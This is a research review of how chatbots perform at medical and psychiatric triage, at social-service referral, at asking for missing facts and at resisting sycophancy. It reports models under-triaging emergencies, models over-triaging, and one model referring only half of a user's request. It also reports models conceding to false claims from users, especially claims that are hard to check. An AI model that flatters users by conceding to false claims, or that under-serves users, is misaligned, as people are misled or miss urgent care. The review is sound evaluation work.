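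Three physicians set the correct urgency levels. Half of the vignettes had one correct level, and the other half had two acceptable neighbouring levels. On the vignettes with one correct level, ChatGPT Health was correct in 35.2% of responses to non-urgent cases, 93.0% at the "within weeks" level, 76.9% at the "24 to 48 hours" level and 48.4% in emergencies. The abstract gives the 35% and 48% in a sentence about dangerous failures, so they are easy to misread as error rates, which were actually 64.8% and 51.6%. The errors in non-urgent cases were mostly advice to see a doctor unnecessarily, and never advice to go to the emergency department. The errors in emergencies were under-triage, meaning advice to seek less urgent care than the patient needed.

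The 51.6% comes from 33 of 64 responses about only two illnesses, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people who lack insulin). The researchers later added four textbook emergencies, and the supplementary tables list the misses for each condition.

| Emergency | Missed with measurements | Missed with symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
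| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis, aortic dissection | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

The headline rate is therefore the average of 88% for asthma and 16% for ketoacidosis. If all six conditions counted equally, it would be 17%. A test made up mostly of strokes and severe allergic reactions might not have revealed the failure on asthma.

ChatGPT Health's explanations suggest how it went wrong. In the asthma case, it noted that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly raised, an early sign of failing breathing, but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. In the ketoacidosis case, it often named the illness correctly but called it early or mild, citing normal potassium and kidney results. It missed this emergency only when it had the laboratory results. Overall, though, measurements raised accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%, mostly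 by ruling out problems in people who were well enough to stay at home. Most people who ask a chatbot from home don't have such measurements.

ChatGPT Health usually recognised the illness. Its mistake was to treat the absence of the most alarming signs as evidence that the patient could wait. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that training data may contain too few extreme cases, but asthma and diabetes are well-known conditions.

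### What changed the advice

In borderline cases, where two levels were acceptable, ChatGPT Health's advice became less stable when a friend or relative played down the symptoms. Its recommendation shifted from the baseline in 13.3% of responses with such a comment and 3.3% without one. The odds ratio was 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), much larger than the fourfold difference in the raw rates because it comes from a model that compares responses within the same case.

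The effect was less dangerous than readers may infer from the odds ratio. Of the 32 shifts that followed a comment, 30 stayed within the range the physicians accepted. The abstract reports that most shifts were towards less urgent care, but only 21 of the 40 total shifts were. In the clear urgent and emergency cases, under-triage was slightly lower with the comment (13.4%) than without it (17.9%), though not significantly, so the comment can't explain the missed asthma attacks.

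Race, sex and barriers to care had no significant effect. In the clear urgent and emergency cases, ChatGPT Health under-triaged Black patients in 17.0% of responses and white patients in 14.3%. The rates for women and men were also 17.0% and 14.3%. The rate was 14.3% for patients who faced a barrier to care and 17.0% for those who did not.

The design can isolate conditional effects because it varies the patient while keeping the illness the same, but the study was too small to rule such effects out. Its results are compatible with an under-triage rate for Black patients from 8 percentage points lower to 14 percentage points higher than for white patients.

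ChatGPT Health also has a banner that directs people in crisis to a suicide helpline, but it appeared unpredictably. In one scenario, a patient reported thoughts of taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt contained only symptoms and history, and in none of the 16 when the prompt also included normal laboratory results. In another scenario, laboratory results had the opposite effect. Normal blood tests reveal almost nothing about the risk of suicide, so they should not have affected whether the banner appeared. Of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, 10 never produced the banner.

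### The dispute over the format

An OpenAI spokesperson said the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, according to the medical magazine Pulse. The prompts did resemble an exam, because they required the system to answer with a single letter from A to D, use only the information in the message, and choose an answer even where it would normally ask a question.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tried to find out how much of the failure came from this format. ChatGPT Health was not available in their region, so they tested general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

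Their first experiment used five models and 17 new scenarios, which language models wrote under a physician's direction. The models chose the right level in 63.6% of responses under exam conditions and 70.1% when they received natural messages and answered freely. For one asthma case, the researchers changed only the form of the answer, with 25 attempts in each format. When the models had to answer with a letter, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times, and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. In free text, all three recommended emergency care every time. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats. Requiring a letter answer can therefore cause a failure by itself, at least in some models.

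The overall gain of 6.4 points is harder to interpret, because the natural condition removed both the exam format and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message). The new ketoacidosis scenario was also much more severe than the original, with a patient who had gone three days without insulin and was vomiting and breathing fast.

The latest version of the paper adds a second experiment, whose overall result went in the opposite direction. The researchers gave six models the 60 original vignettes in four formats. A physician checked that the patient-style rewrites kept the originals' facts and urgency.

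| Wording and form of answer | Correct on all 60 vignettes | Under-triage on the four emergency vignettes | Symptom-only asthma sent to emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, one letter | 81.8% | 16.7% | 4 of 12 |
| Original, free text | 80.6% | 35.4% | 1 of 6 |
| Patient-style, free text | 78.7% | 50.0% | 0 of 12 |
| Patient-style, one letter | 84.4% | 20.8% | 2 of 12 |

Accuracy was lowest of the four conditions for natural messages with free-text answers and highest for natural messages where the answer had to be a letter. Fraile Navarro and colleagues now say their earlier claim that natural interaction rescues triage does not hold in general. They also changed the paper's title, which had attributed the failures to format and "not model capability".

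Much of the high under-triage rate in free text depends on how the researchers scored it. Two language models converted each answer into one of the four levels by judging its main recommendation. They assigned every answer marked as under-triage to the "24 to 48 hours" level. But these answers typically told the patient to be seen the same day, or to check their blood sugar and go to the emergency department if it was high. The four-level scale has no level for that advice. Of all the free-text answers, 60% made the next step depend on something the model didn't know, and 37% asked the patient a question, which the patient could have answered in real use.

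The researchers concede several weaknesses in their scoring and design. The two judging models scored the free-text answers and disagreed on 11.5% of the patient-style ones, while the letter answers needed no interpretation. One physician, who was also an author, checked a small sample of the difficult answers and rated 20 of 23 as safe, but often disagreed with the original study about the right level. The letter and free-text answers also came from separate runs. The experiment therefore can't separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it. Yet the paper's discussion describes the advice in the two formats as identical, which the design can't establish.

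The six general-purpose models' 17% under-triage rate should be compared with a rate of 25% for ChatGPT Health, not 52%, because the second experiment used only the baseline version of each vignette, without the variations in race, sex, companions and barriers. ChatGPT Health had missed one of the four emergencies on those versions, so the 25% is based on only four responses. Its overall score on them was 80.0%, close to the six models' 81.8%.

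### Psychiatric emergencies

Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, tested whether chatbots recognise mental health emergencies, where laboratory results are often of little help. They used 112 vignettes, a quarter of them emergencies. A language model wrote the vignettes, a psychiatrist checked them, and another model turned each into a long message written as if from the patient or someone close to them. The messages contained every fact needed for the triage decision.

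The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B accounted for 14 of the misses, and the other 13 chatbots together missed about 2.5%. Among cases that at least three-quarters of clinicians rated as emergencies, the chatbots under-triaged 8.1% overall.

In 20 of the 23 misses, the patient was deteriorating or could no longer look after themselves or their dependants. The chatbots usually identified this but still chose the "24 to 48 hours" level, often because the patient had no suicidal intent, was not violent or lacked some other standard sign of an emergency. Seven of the 15 chatbots missed a person with severe panic disorder who had barely eaten for five days and could not stay safe without supervision. Five missed a patient with dementia and delirium who was refusing food, fluids and essential medication.

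As in the asthma result, the system had the important facts but gave too much weight to the absence of a familiar warning sign. The chatbots in this test missed few emergencies overall, so the pattern doesn't depend on the high error rate in the ChatGPT Health study.

The answer format made little difference here. The chatbots recognised 94.4% of the emergencies when they chose one of the four levels, and 96.2% when the researchers removed the levels and asked for one sentence of advice.

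The chatbots missed few emergencies, but they often recommended care that was too urgent, which accounted for 763 of the 786 wrong answers. Seven chatbots missed no emergencies, but one of them, GPT-5.4, was right on only 2 of the 28 cases that needed an assessment within a week. A chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would also miss no emergencies, and users might soon stop believing it. The chatbots still ranked cases by urgency fairly well. Adjusting each chatbot's cut-off points between urgency levels raised average accuracy from 51.4% to 68.2% without reducing the detection of emergencies.

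Newer models were not consistently better at detecting emergencies. In four comparisons of an older and a newer model from the same family, the share of emergencies recognised changed by +7.1, −3.6, 0 and +4.2 percentage points. Longer reasoning did not clearly help either. In a single run with a detailed triage instruction, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right triage level in 81.7% of cases with extended reasoning and 86.7% without it.

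The problem persists in recent consumer models. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a 2026 study of questions about breathing and lung problems, found under-triage in 8% of high-risk responses from ChatGPT-5.5, 16% from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% from Grok 4.1. Each figure is based on only 50 responses.

### Triage as a conversation

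A natural response to the dispute over format is to let the model ask questions. In *ELICITED*, Zhu, Shi and Zhou (2026) built simulated conversations from 4,041 real emergency-department records. One model played the clinician and another the patient, who could reveal only what the records supported.

The 11 models could ask questions, but after ten rounds they had obtained between 58% and 68% of the facts the patient could have reported. For medical history and medication, they had obtained between 43% and 57%.

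In a separate test, all the models read the same completed conversations and predicted which of five urgency levels the hospital had recorded. GPT-5.6 chose a less urgent level than the hospital in 37.3% of cases and Claude Fable 5 in 41.3%, while the open-weight models ranged from 33.7% to 62.1%. These rates include errors of a single level, so they are not comparable with the rates of missed emergencies in the other studies. The hospital's level also reflects how many tests and treatments the patient was likely to need, which a model may estimate differently without being unsafe. Errors of several levels were rarer, particularly for GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.

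### Whether stated confidence gave a warning

A missed emergency would do less harm if the system sounded unsure. ChatGPT Health gave a confidence score with every answer. The journal's *Peer Review File* (2026) reports that average confidence was 79.3% for correct answers and 76.1% for wrong ones. This small difference arose because some cases were easier than others. Within the same case, confidence did not predict whether the answer was right.

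The chatbots in the psychiatric test rated their confidence as high for all 23 emergencies they missed. But they gave the same rating to 95.6% of all their answers, so it was almost no help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

Results were slightly better on the hospital-records test. Zhu and colleagues looked at severe errors, where a model assigned one of the two least urgent levels to a patient the hospital had placed in one of the two most urgent. Most models with enough of these errors to compare were about as confident in them as in their correct answers, or more confident. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident on average when they made severe errors. Their confidence scores therefore give some warning of these errors, but a lower average does not show how many of them a given confidence threshold would catch.

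### What survives the dispute

The 52% figure comes from two illnesses, one of which accounts for 28 of the 33 misses, so it is not a reliable estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. One of the journal's reviewers pointed out that repeating the same cases with small variations adds little information if the variations rarely change the answer. The rate for the same four vignettes in other models also varied between 17% and 50% depending on the format.

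The contrast between textbook and less obvious emergencies is more robust. ChatGPT Health missed none of the 128 textbook prompts but 33 of the 64 others. It answered both kinds in the same format, so having to choose a letter can't by itself explain the difference, although it may cause more errors in borderline cases. The researchers ran the textbook cases more than two weeks after the main test, so an update to the system could explain part of the difference.

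The models failed most consistently on the symptom-only asthma case. ChatGPT Health missed it in 15 of 16 responses, and the six general-purpose models missed it in most responses in each of the four formats. However, the physician who checked the answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not accept that the patient had to go to the emergency department at once. If other emergency doctors agree with that physician, some of these misses reflect disagreement about the correct answer. The psychiatric results don't depend on this case, and they show the same tendency to wait for a standard warning sign.

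None of these tests measured how often similar cases appeared in the training data, so they don't show that rarity caused the errors. A direct test would pair textbook and less obvious versions of the same illness that clinicians had agreed in advance were equally urgent. The model could ask questions and receive scripted answers, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose, and researchers would then score its advice.

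Another reviewer objected that people in a true emergency are more likely to call an ambulance than to ask a chatbot. This is probably right for a stroke or a severe allergic reaction, which ChatGPT Health handled well. Someone who is short of breath but still able to talk has more reason to ask a chatbot whether treatment can wait until tomorrow.

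## Requests with several needs, missing facts or contradictions

Most triage tests give the model a single, fully described problem. In real life, people who ask for help often have several problems, leave out facts or contradict themselves, and sometimes they want something that doesn't exist.

Someone who needs both food and help with rent may be free at different times for each, so the system has to track each set of conditions separately and finish both searches. If the person leaves out a fact that would change the answer, the system has to notice and ask. If two statements conflict, it has to find out which is true before it acts on either. If nothing matches the person's first choice, it has to ask which condition can change, then change only that one. For example, someone who wants a free clinic on a Saturday may accept a weekday but not a fee.

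### Testing the complications separately

The Indiana benchmark HoosierHelp varies most of these complications independently. Li and colleagues ran seven models through the same 240 simulated conversations. Half of the users had one need and half had two. Half could get a service that matched their first choice, and the rest had to accept an alternative. Each of five user behaviors appeared in 48 conversations: plain answers, contradictions, impatience, rambling, and requests for something the chatbot couldn't do, such as paying a bill.

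The chatbot can search by type of service, location, time, method of contact, the user's documents and eligibility. The search returns only services that meet every condition entered. The chatbot must then choose from those results, and each need has exactly one right service. The researchers separately scored whether the search conditions exactly matched the user's requirements and whether the final referral was exactly right.

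GPT-5.4 had the best score for search conditions, at 38.8%, while Qwen3.7-Max had the best score for referrals, at 67.5%. A flawed search can still lead to the right referral. A chatbot that doesn't ask about documents may still find the right service for one user, but it may send the next to an office that turns them away for lack of photo ID. The search score also penalises some harmless differences, such as listing every method of contact instead of leaving the field blank.

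The table gives the percentage of conversations that ended in exactly the right referral.

| Model | One need | Two needs | First choice available | Alternative needed | Plain answers | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 68.3 | 66.7 | 82.5 | 52.5 | 85.4 | 41.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.2 | 64.2 | 72.5 | 55.8 | 81.3 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 64.2 | 59.2 | 85.0 | 38.3 | 64.6 | 50.0 |
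| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.5 | 57.5 | 69.2 | 45.8 | 81.3 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 64.2 | 50.0 | 78.3 | 35.8 | 72.9 | 12.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 56.7 | 57.5 | 69.2 | 45.0 | 83.3 | 10.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 59.2 | 31.7 | 60.8 | 30.0 | 56.3 | 22.9 |

### Two needs are not always harder than one

For five of the seven models, a second need changed the result by five points or less. This is better than it looks, because both referrals had to be right. If GPT-5.4 had a 64.2% chance of getting each referral right, independently of the other, it would get both right 41% of the time. Its errors probably cluster in particular conversations, since one mistake about the user's location can make both referrals wrong. The needs in the two-need conversations may also have been easier. GPT-OSS-120B did much worse with two needs, scoring 31.7%, close to the 35% that independent errors would produce.

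Some models miss one of the needs in a request. In one logged conversation, a user told Qwen3.6-35B-A3B that they needed help with public safety and food. They gave a ZIP code, said the safety service had to be open 24 hours a day, and asked for food on Thursday between 5 and 6 pm. The model searched for public safety, found the local police department and ended the conversation with that referral. It never searched for food, although the database contained a pantry that met the conditions. The user had been clear and cooperative, and the model's instructions required it to return one service for each need. The log omits the message sent with the referral, so it doesn't show whether the model told the user that half the request was unfinished.

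### When the first choice is unavailable

Every model scored 17 to 47 points lower when the user had to accept an alternative. The models had instructions to ask, after an empty search, whether the location, time or method of contact could change.

In another logged case, a user wanted tax help in one ZIP code on Friday between 12:30 and 2:30 pm, and no service matched. The user would have accepted the town of Rising Sun at the same time, but Qwen3.6-35B-A3B did not ask. It dropped the time from its search, then replaced the ZIP code with a whole county, and recommended an office that fitted neither the user's schedule nor the location they would have accepted. A user who trusted this referral could lose an afternoon.

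### Contradictions and the turn limit

Contradictions caused the largest falls for most models. The simulated user gives the true fact if the chatbot asks, but Li and colleagues conclude that the models rarely recognised that a contradiction needed clearing up before they searched.

The benchmark's limit of eight turns may explain part of the fall. GPT-5.4 averaged 7.73 turns with these users, compared with 6.23 when users answered plainly. An average that high means at least 73% of its conversations reached the eighth turn. A conversation that ends without a referral counts as wrong, so in some failures the model may have asked the right question but run out of turns. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B averaged only 4.08 turns with these users and had the best score, 50.0%. Li and colleagues don't report how many conversations ran out of turns. A rerun with a higher limit would show how much the limit mattered.

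Impatience reduced accuracy much less. GPT-5.4 was right in 81.3% of conversations with impatient users, the same as with plain users, but in 66.7% of those with users who rambled.

### What this means for people with several problems

The "multi-issue" hypothesis is that AI systems serve people worse when those people bring several problems at once. The HoosierHelp results support this for GPT-OSS-120B and probably for Qwen3.6-27B, but not for the other five models. They much more strongly support the narrower claim that requests are harder when the first choice is unavailable or the user's statements conflict. Someone with several needs might run into these complications more often, because each need has its own opening hours and eligibility rules. The benchmark can't test this or show how common such requests are in real use, because it fixes how often each complication occurs.

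The samples are also small. With 48 conversations, GPT-5.4's 18.8% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. The labels on the logged cases suggest that the same 48 user profiles recur under each of the five behaviours, which would leave only 24 different profiles with two needs. All the services are in one US state. The researchers removed about 6,000 of the original 9,987 records, many because their hours or document rules were too unclear to code, but a real directory contains those records too. Li and colleagues recommend that any live service include human oversight and a way to pass callers to a person.

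### Asking for missing facts

HoosierHelp's instructions list the facts that the chatbot should collect. An ordinary chatbot has no such list and rarely asks for missing facts. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, analysed 5,000 real requests to a commercial AI assistant and judged that more than half lacked important information. Across seven models, from small open ones to frontier systems, fewer than 11% of these requests led to a follow-up question. Many may not have needed one. Someone who asks for a laptop recommendation without giving a budget can use an answer that covers several price ranges. But if the model assumes a budget without saying so, the user may not realise that a different assumption would have changed the advice.

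Models are better at noticing gaps when the task directs them to look. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, built 5,251 problems with known missing facts. Models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash almost never mistook an incomplete logic problem for a complete one, but they were much worse at judging how much was missing. When a problem lacked two facts, the models underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it, and no model chose the right set of facts more than 40% of the time. Given the missing facts, they solved the problems correctly, so the difficulty was knowing what to ask.

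When a useful second question followed a poor first one, 12 of 14 models gathered enough information nearly as often as when they began with a useful question. In problems based on medical guidelines, models that asked questions in the wrong order were less accurate, even when they eventually collected every fact. For example, whether pelvic pain is acute or chronic determines which examination should come next.

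Training can make models ask more often. Zhang and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, which then drew out missing information on over 88% of vague requests without asking needlessly about complete ones. Simply instructing models to ask works less well. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing fact. By the Codex test, the gain from training suggests that models could already ask more often than they do, while their errors on Huang and colleagues' problems look more like limits of ability.

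Sometimes the user can't supply the missing facts. In *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries*, Lim, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested 2024 models on medical exam questions, removing one kind of information at a time. On the larger of their two question sets, accuracy fell most without the findings of a physical examination or laboratory tests, which people at home seldom have.

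A model may also face a question where every answer it is considering is wrong. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on medical questions after replacing the correct option with a way to decline. On difficult cases from a medical journal, with three wrong answers still on offer, GPT-5.2 chose the replacement about half the time when it was "None of the above", 25% of the time when it was "I don't know" and 20% of the time when it was "I need assistance". Otherwise it picked a wrong answer, so it chose a wrong diagnosis more often when declining meant admitting ignorance. The three options don't mean quite the same thing, because a model that has ruled out every answer does know something. Like the letter answers in the ChatGPT Health study, the format also prevents the model from explaining its doubts.

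### Facts that arrive one at a time

A user who supplies all the facts may still spread them over several messages. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much this hurts models' performance by splitting complete instructions into pieces. In one example, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. The user says only in later messages that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses two to melting every 15 minutes.

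Fifteen models scored 39% lower on average when an instruction arrived in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. Rewording explains little of this drop, because models kept 95% of their performance when all the pieces came in a single message. Their best attempts got somewhat worse, but the gap between good and bad attempts at the same task more than doubled. The models tended to answer before they had all the facts, then build on their wrong answer when more facts arrived. For the two models tested with different numbers of pieces, splitting an instruction in two was enough to lower performance.

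Newer models still show the effect, to very different degrees. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) tested ten models that answered factual questions with the help of a document search. Spreading a question over several turns lowered scores by 11.7% on average when the system searched with the whole conversation. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 5.4 points out of 100, while Gemma 4 31B lost only 0.7, although its answers varied nearly twice as much between runs. The tasks differ from the earlier ones, so the smaller loss doesn't measure progress. The scoring also favored split questions, because they gave a model several chances to answer and only the best answer in each conversation counted. Even when the search found every necessary document in both versions, the split version scored 11.6 points lower.

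Training can reduce this weakness. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), training that taught Llama-3.1-8B to wait for the remaining facts raised its accuracy on split instructions from 44.7% to 71.7%.

On *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a benchmark built from patients' own questions and follow-ups, GPT-5's score also fell, from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next. This result is harder to interpret because the follow-ups may be harder questions.

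### Facts that change or conflict

Users also revise what they said earlier. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by up to about 30% in relative terms when the user's aim changed during a conversation. One cause is that models treat withdrawn statements as if they still applied (*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, 2026). In the tests for *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an outdated price after the user had revised it several times, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were more reliable.

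Real conflicts are usually less obvious than "Thursday works, but I cannot do Thursday". Wang, Zhu and Ning (2026), in *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human–LLM Dialogue*, give the example of a user who plans a trip for a wife and children, then asks for a wine-pairing dinner and a late-night jazz show. Sixteen models pointed out such conflicts in 19.8% of cases on average. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 28.3% and GPT-5.5 in 30.0%. Some of these conflicts are debatable, since parents can hire a babysitter. But the models also did poorly when the researchers asked them directly whether a message conflicted with earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised 40.0% of the conflicts and GPT-5.5 only 11.7%, so at least some of the failures were failures to detect the conflict.

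The newest models do much better when they can check a record. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, gave agents tasks such as cancelling a reservation, where a search reported two matching records but displayed only one. Most of 36 earlier agents acted on the record they could see. The newest Claude and GPT models always opened the other record and then held off acting. When a person describes their own circumstances, there is often no record to check, so the model can only ask.

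### Where real users lose information

So far, all the conversations in which models had to gather facts used simulated users. The best evidence on real people comes from a randomised trial at Oxford, which Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. In 2024 they gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios and asked what care the patient needed and which conditions might explain the symptoms. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while those in the control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website.

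When the models received the full scenario directly, with no user involved, they identified at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. They chose the right level of care about as often as the control group, but were worse at identifying a relevant condition.

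The transcripts show that information was lost both from user to model and from model to user. The models' responses included a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, well below their results when given the full text, partly because users hadn't provided enough information. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and the user added symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two users described symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

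More information was lost between the model's reply and the user's decision. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions that users finally listed, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than picking from the suggestions at random, so a correct suggestion was of limited use to them.

The trial used older models, and its participants read about someone else's symptoms. The scenarios also described common illnesses, so the results aren't specific to difficult requests. But they show that a model's score on a complete description can be a poor guide to how well it helps people.

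The trial also casts doubt on simulated users. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with GPT-4o, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and their results did not show which scenarios real people would find hardest. HoosierHelp simulates its users with a similar model, GPT-4.1-mini. These users answer each question fully and settle a contradiction as soon as the chatbot asks. Real callers may do neither, which would make the chatbot's task harder. But real callers could also write back after a bad answer, such as the police department's number in response to a request for food, whereas the benchmark ends the conversation there.

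## Agreeing with the user when a claim is hard to check

Real callers may also insist on something false, and the chatbot then has to disagree with them. Sycophancy is agreeing with or pleasing the user instead of answering correctly. Recent studies suggest that it depends heavily on how much work it takes to check whether a claim is true.

### How training can reward agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace the problem to preference-based training, where a reward model learns to predict which answers raters will prefer. If raters favour answers that agree with the user, the reward model scores those answers higher, and training makes agreement more common. This can happen even when raters don't want flattery, because if they can't tell that the user is wrong, an answer that confirms the user's view may look more helpful than one that disputes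 it.

A simplified version of the theory treats all agreeing answers as equally good in the raters' eyes, and all correcting answers likewise. Let p be the probability that the model agrees with a false claim before this training and p′ the probability afterwards. Let q be the share of comparisons in which raters prefer agreement, and β the strength of the training. Then

p′ / (1 − p′) = p / (1 − p) × (q / (1 − q))^β

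Suppose that raters who can check a claim prefer the correction 90% of the time, while raters who can't check it prefer agreement 60% of the time. Agreement then wins 20% of comparisons on an easy claim that 80% of raters can check, and 55% on a hard claim that 10% can check. With β = 5, a model that agreed half the time before training would afterward almost never agree with the easy claim, but would agree with the hard one 73% of the time.

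The increase also depends on how often the model agreed with the hard claim before training. If it had agreed only 1% of the time, the figure would rise to just 2.7%. Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this result. The change is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of agreeing before training, so it almost disappears when the model already gives the same answer nearly every time. Training should therefore have the strongest effect on claims that raters can't check and the model answers inconsistently. This is an inference from the theorem, but the same paper's experiments do show that rewards favouring agreement are common. Replacing human raters with AI graders would not necessarily help, since a confident write-up can mislead them too.

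### Counting the clues

Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, measured verification cost with logic puzzles. For a wrong answer a and a set of clues C, the cost is the smallest number of clues that together rule the answer out:

min_k(a) = min{ |S| : S ⊆ C, and S and a cannot all be true }

A small puzzle shows how this works. Ana, Ben and Cal each live in one of three houses, and each has a different pet: a cat, a dog or a fish. There are three clues.

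1. Ben has the fish.
2. Ana lives in house 1.
3. The dog lives in house 3.

Ana can't have the dog, because she lives in house 1, and Ben has the fish. So Cal has the dog and Ana has the cat.

Suppose a user insists that Cal has the fish. Clue 1 is enough to refute this, so the verification cost is 1. Now suppose the user insists that Cal has the cat. Ben has the fish, so Ana would have to have the dog and live in house 3, but she lives in house 1. This argument needs all three clues. Without clue 1, Ben could have the dog and Ana the fish. Without clue 2, Ana could live in house 3 with the dog, and without clue 3, the dog could live in house 1 with Ana. The verification cost is therefore 3, which shows that it depends on the answer the user insists on as well as on the question.

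The study used 12 larger puzzles with two questions each. For the shallow question, one clue was enough to refute the answer the user pushed. For the deep question, refuting it took 4, 8, 12 or 16 clues, a count the researchers confirmed with solver programs.

### Eight models under pressure

The full test had 200 items: 50 on common facts, 50 on reasoning, 50 on questions without a settled answer and 50 on mental health. The model first answered each question with no hint of what the user thought. The user then pushed a particular answer three times, more directly each time. Of the 13 kinds of pressure, one was plain repetition, eight added a fallacy such as an appeal to the user's expertise, and four added an emotion such as joy or despair.

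The test covered eight models with reasoning switched off, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3 Flash. It also covered Sonnet 5 and Luna with reasoning at maximum. Two other AI models labelled the 103,939 replies. In a sample of 120 replies where those two agreed, the majority label from three human annotators matched theirs in 118. The main measure is the share of conversations in which the model's last reply backed the user's answer, excluding those where its first reply already did.

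| Type of question | Example of what the user pushes | Share of models' last replies that back it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain facts | The capital of France is Lyon | 1.3% |
| Shallow puzzles | An answer that one clue refutes | 6.4% |
| Systems of linear equations | Wrong values for four to eight unknowns | 6.4% |
| Deep puzzles | An answer that takes 4 to 16 clues to refute | 29.7% |
| Unknowable quantities | An exact count of the stars in a small galaxy | 8.0% |
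| Contested policy | One side of the abortion debate | 13.1% |
| Personal choices | A warm bath rather than a slow walk | 77.0% |

The concession rate on puzzles rose from 6.4% when one clue refuted the answer to 48.0% when it took 12 or 16. Puzzle size can't explain the whole rise, although puzzles with longer refutations were also bigger. Every model conceded more often on deep questions, which took more clues to refute, than on shallow ones from the same puzzle, by 7 to 43 percentage points. The rise was also abrupt. GLM-5.2 conceded in 13.2% of conversations at four clues and 66.7% at eight, while Sonnet 5 stayed near zero up to eight clues and reached 29.7% at twelve. Each level had only three deep questions, so the exact points where models start to concede are uncertain.

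A deep question is also harder to solve than its shallow partner, so the pairs alone don't show whether models gave in because the claim was hard to check or because the problem was hard to solve. The linear equations help separate these explanations. Solving eight equations with eight unknowns is laborious, but anyone can test a proposed solution by putting its values into one equation. Without reasoning, Luna solved none of these systems on its first attempt, yet its last reply backed the user's wrong solution in only 1.2% of conversations. So a problem can be far too hard for a model to solve without making the model easy to mislead, as long as it can easily check the user's answer.

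The 77.0% endorsement rate for personal choices includes endorsements that aren't errors, such as agreeing with someone who would rather take a bath than a walk. Other choices in this group matter more, such as whether to mute a draining friend for a week or tell them directly how one feels. A model offered crisis resources in 303 conversations, and in 53 of those it also endorsed the choice the user was pushing. These questions have no correct answer to check, so the results depend on how developers trained each model. Endorsement of personal choices ranged from 38.6% for Grok 4.3 to 99.5% for Gemini 3 Flash. On contested policy, where developers usually train models to stay neutral, endorsement ranged from 0.4% for Grok 4.3 to 51.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

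The style of pressure made little difference. Concessions occurred in 15.0% of conversations with plain repetition, 12.9% with fallacies and 13.2% with emotional appeals. In 84.0% of the conversations that ended in a concession, the first concession came right after the first push.

Counting only the last reply understates how often some models gave in. Luna's last reply agreed with the user's wrong answer in 12.5% of deep-puzzle conversations, but at least one of its replies did so in 59.8%. A user who stopped asking after one of those replies would have left with a false confirmation. When models took back their agreement on a question with a known answer, they returned to the right answer only 23% of the time. Otherwise they gave a third answer or took no position.

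### Flips and deference

A model may concede on an item it can answer correctly or on one it can't. To tell these cases apart, Yang and colleagues used the model's first replies in the other 12 conversations about the same item as 12 fresh attempts without pressure. They classed the item as solvable for that model if at least 80% of these replies were right, and as unsolvable if at most 20% were. They call a concession on a solvable item a flip and a concession on an unsolvable item deference.

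On deep puzzles, models flipped in 3.5% of conversations (11 of 310) and deferred in 35.5% (114 of 321). Sonnet 5 flipped in 1 of 80 conversations and deferred in 13 of 24. Very few of these cases fit the usual picture of sycophancy, in which a model has the right answer and gives it up to please the user.

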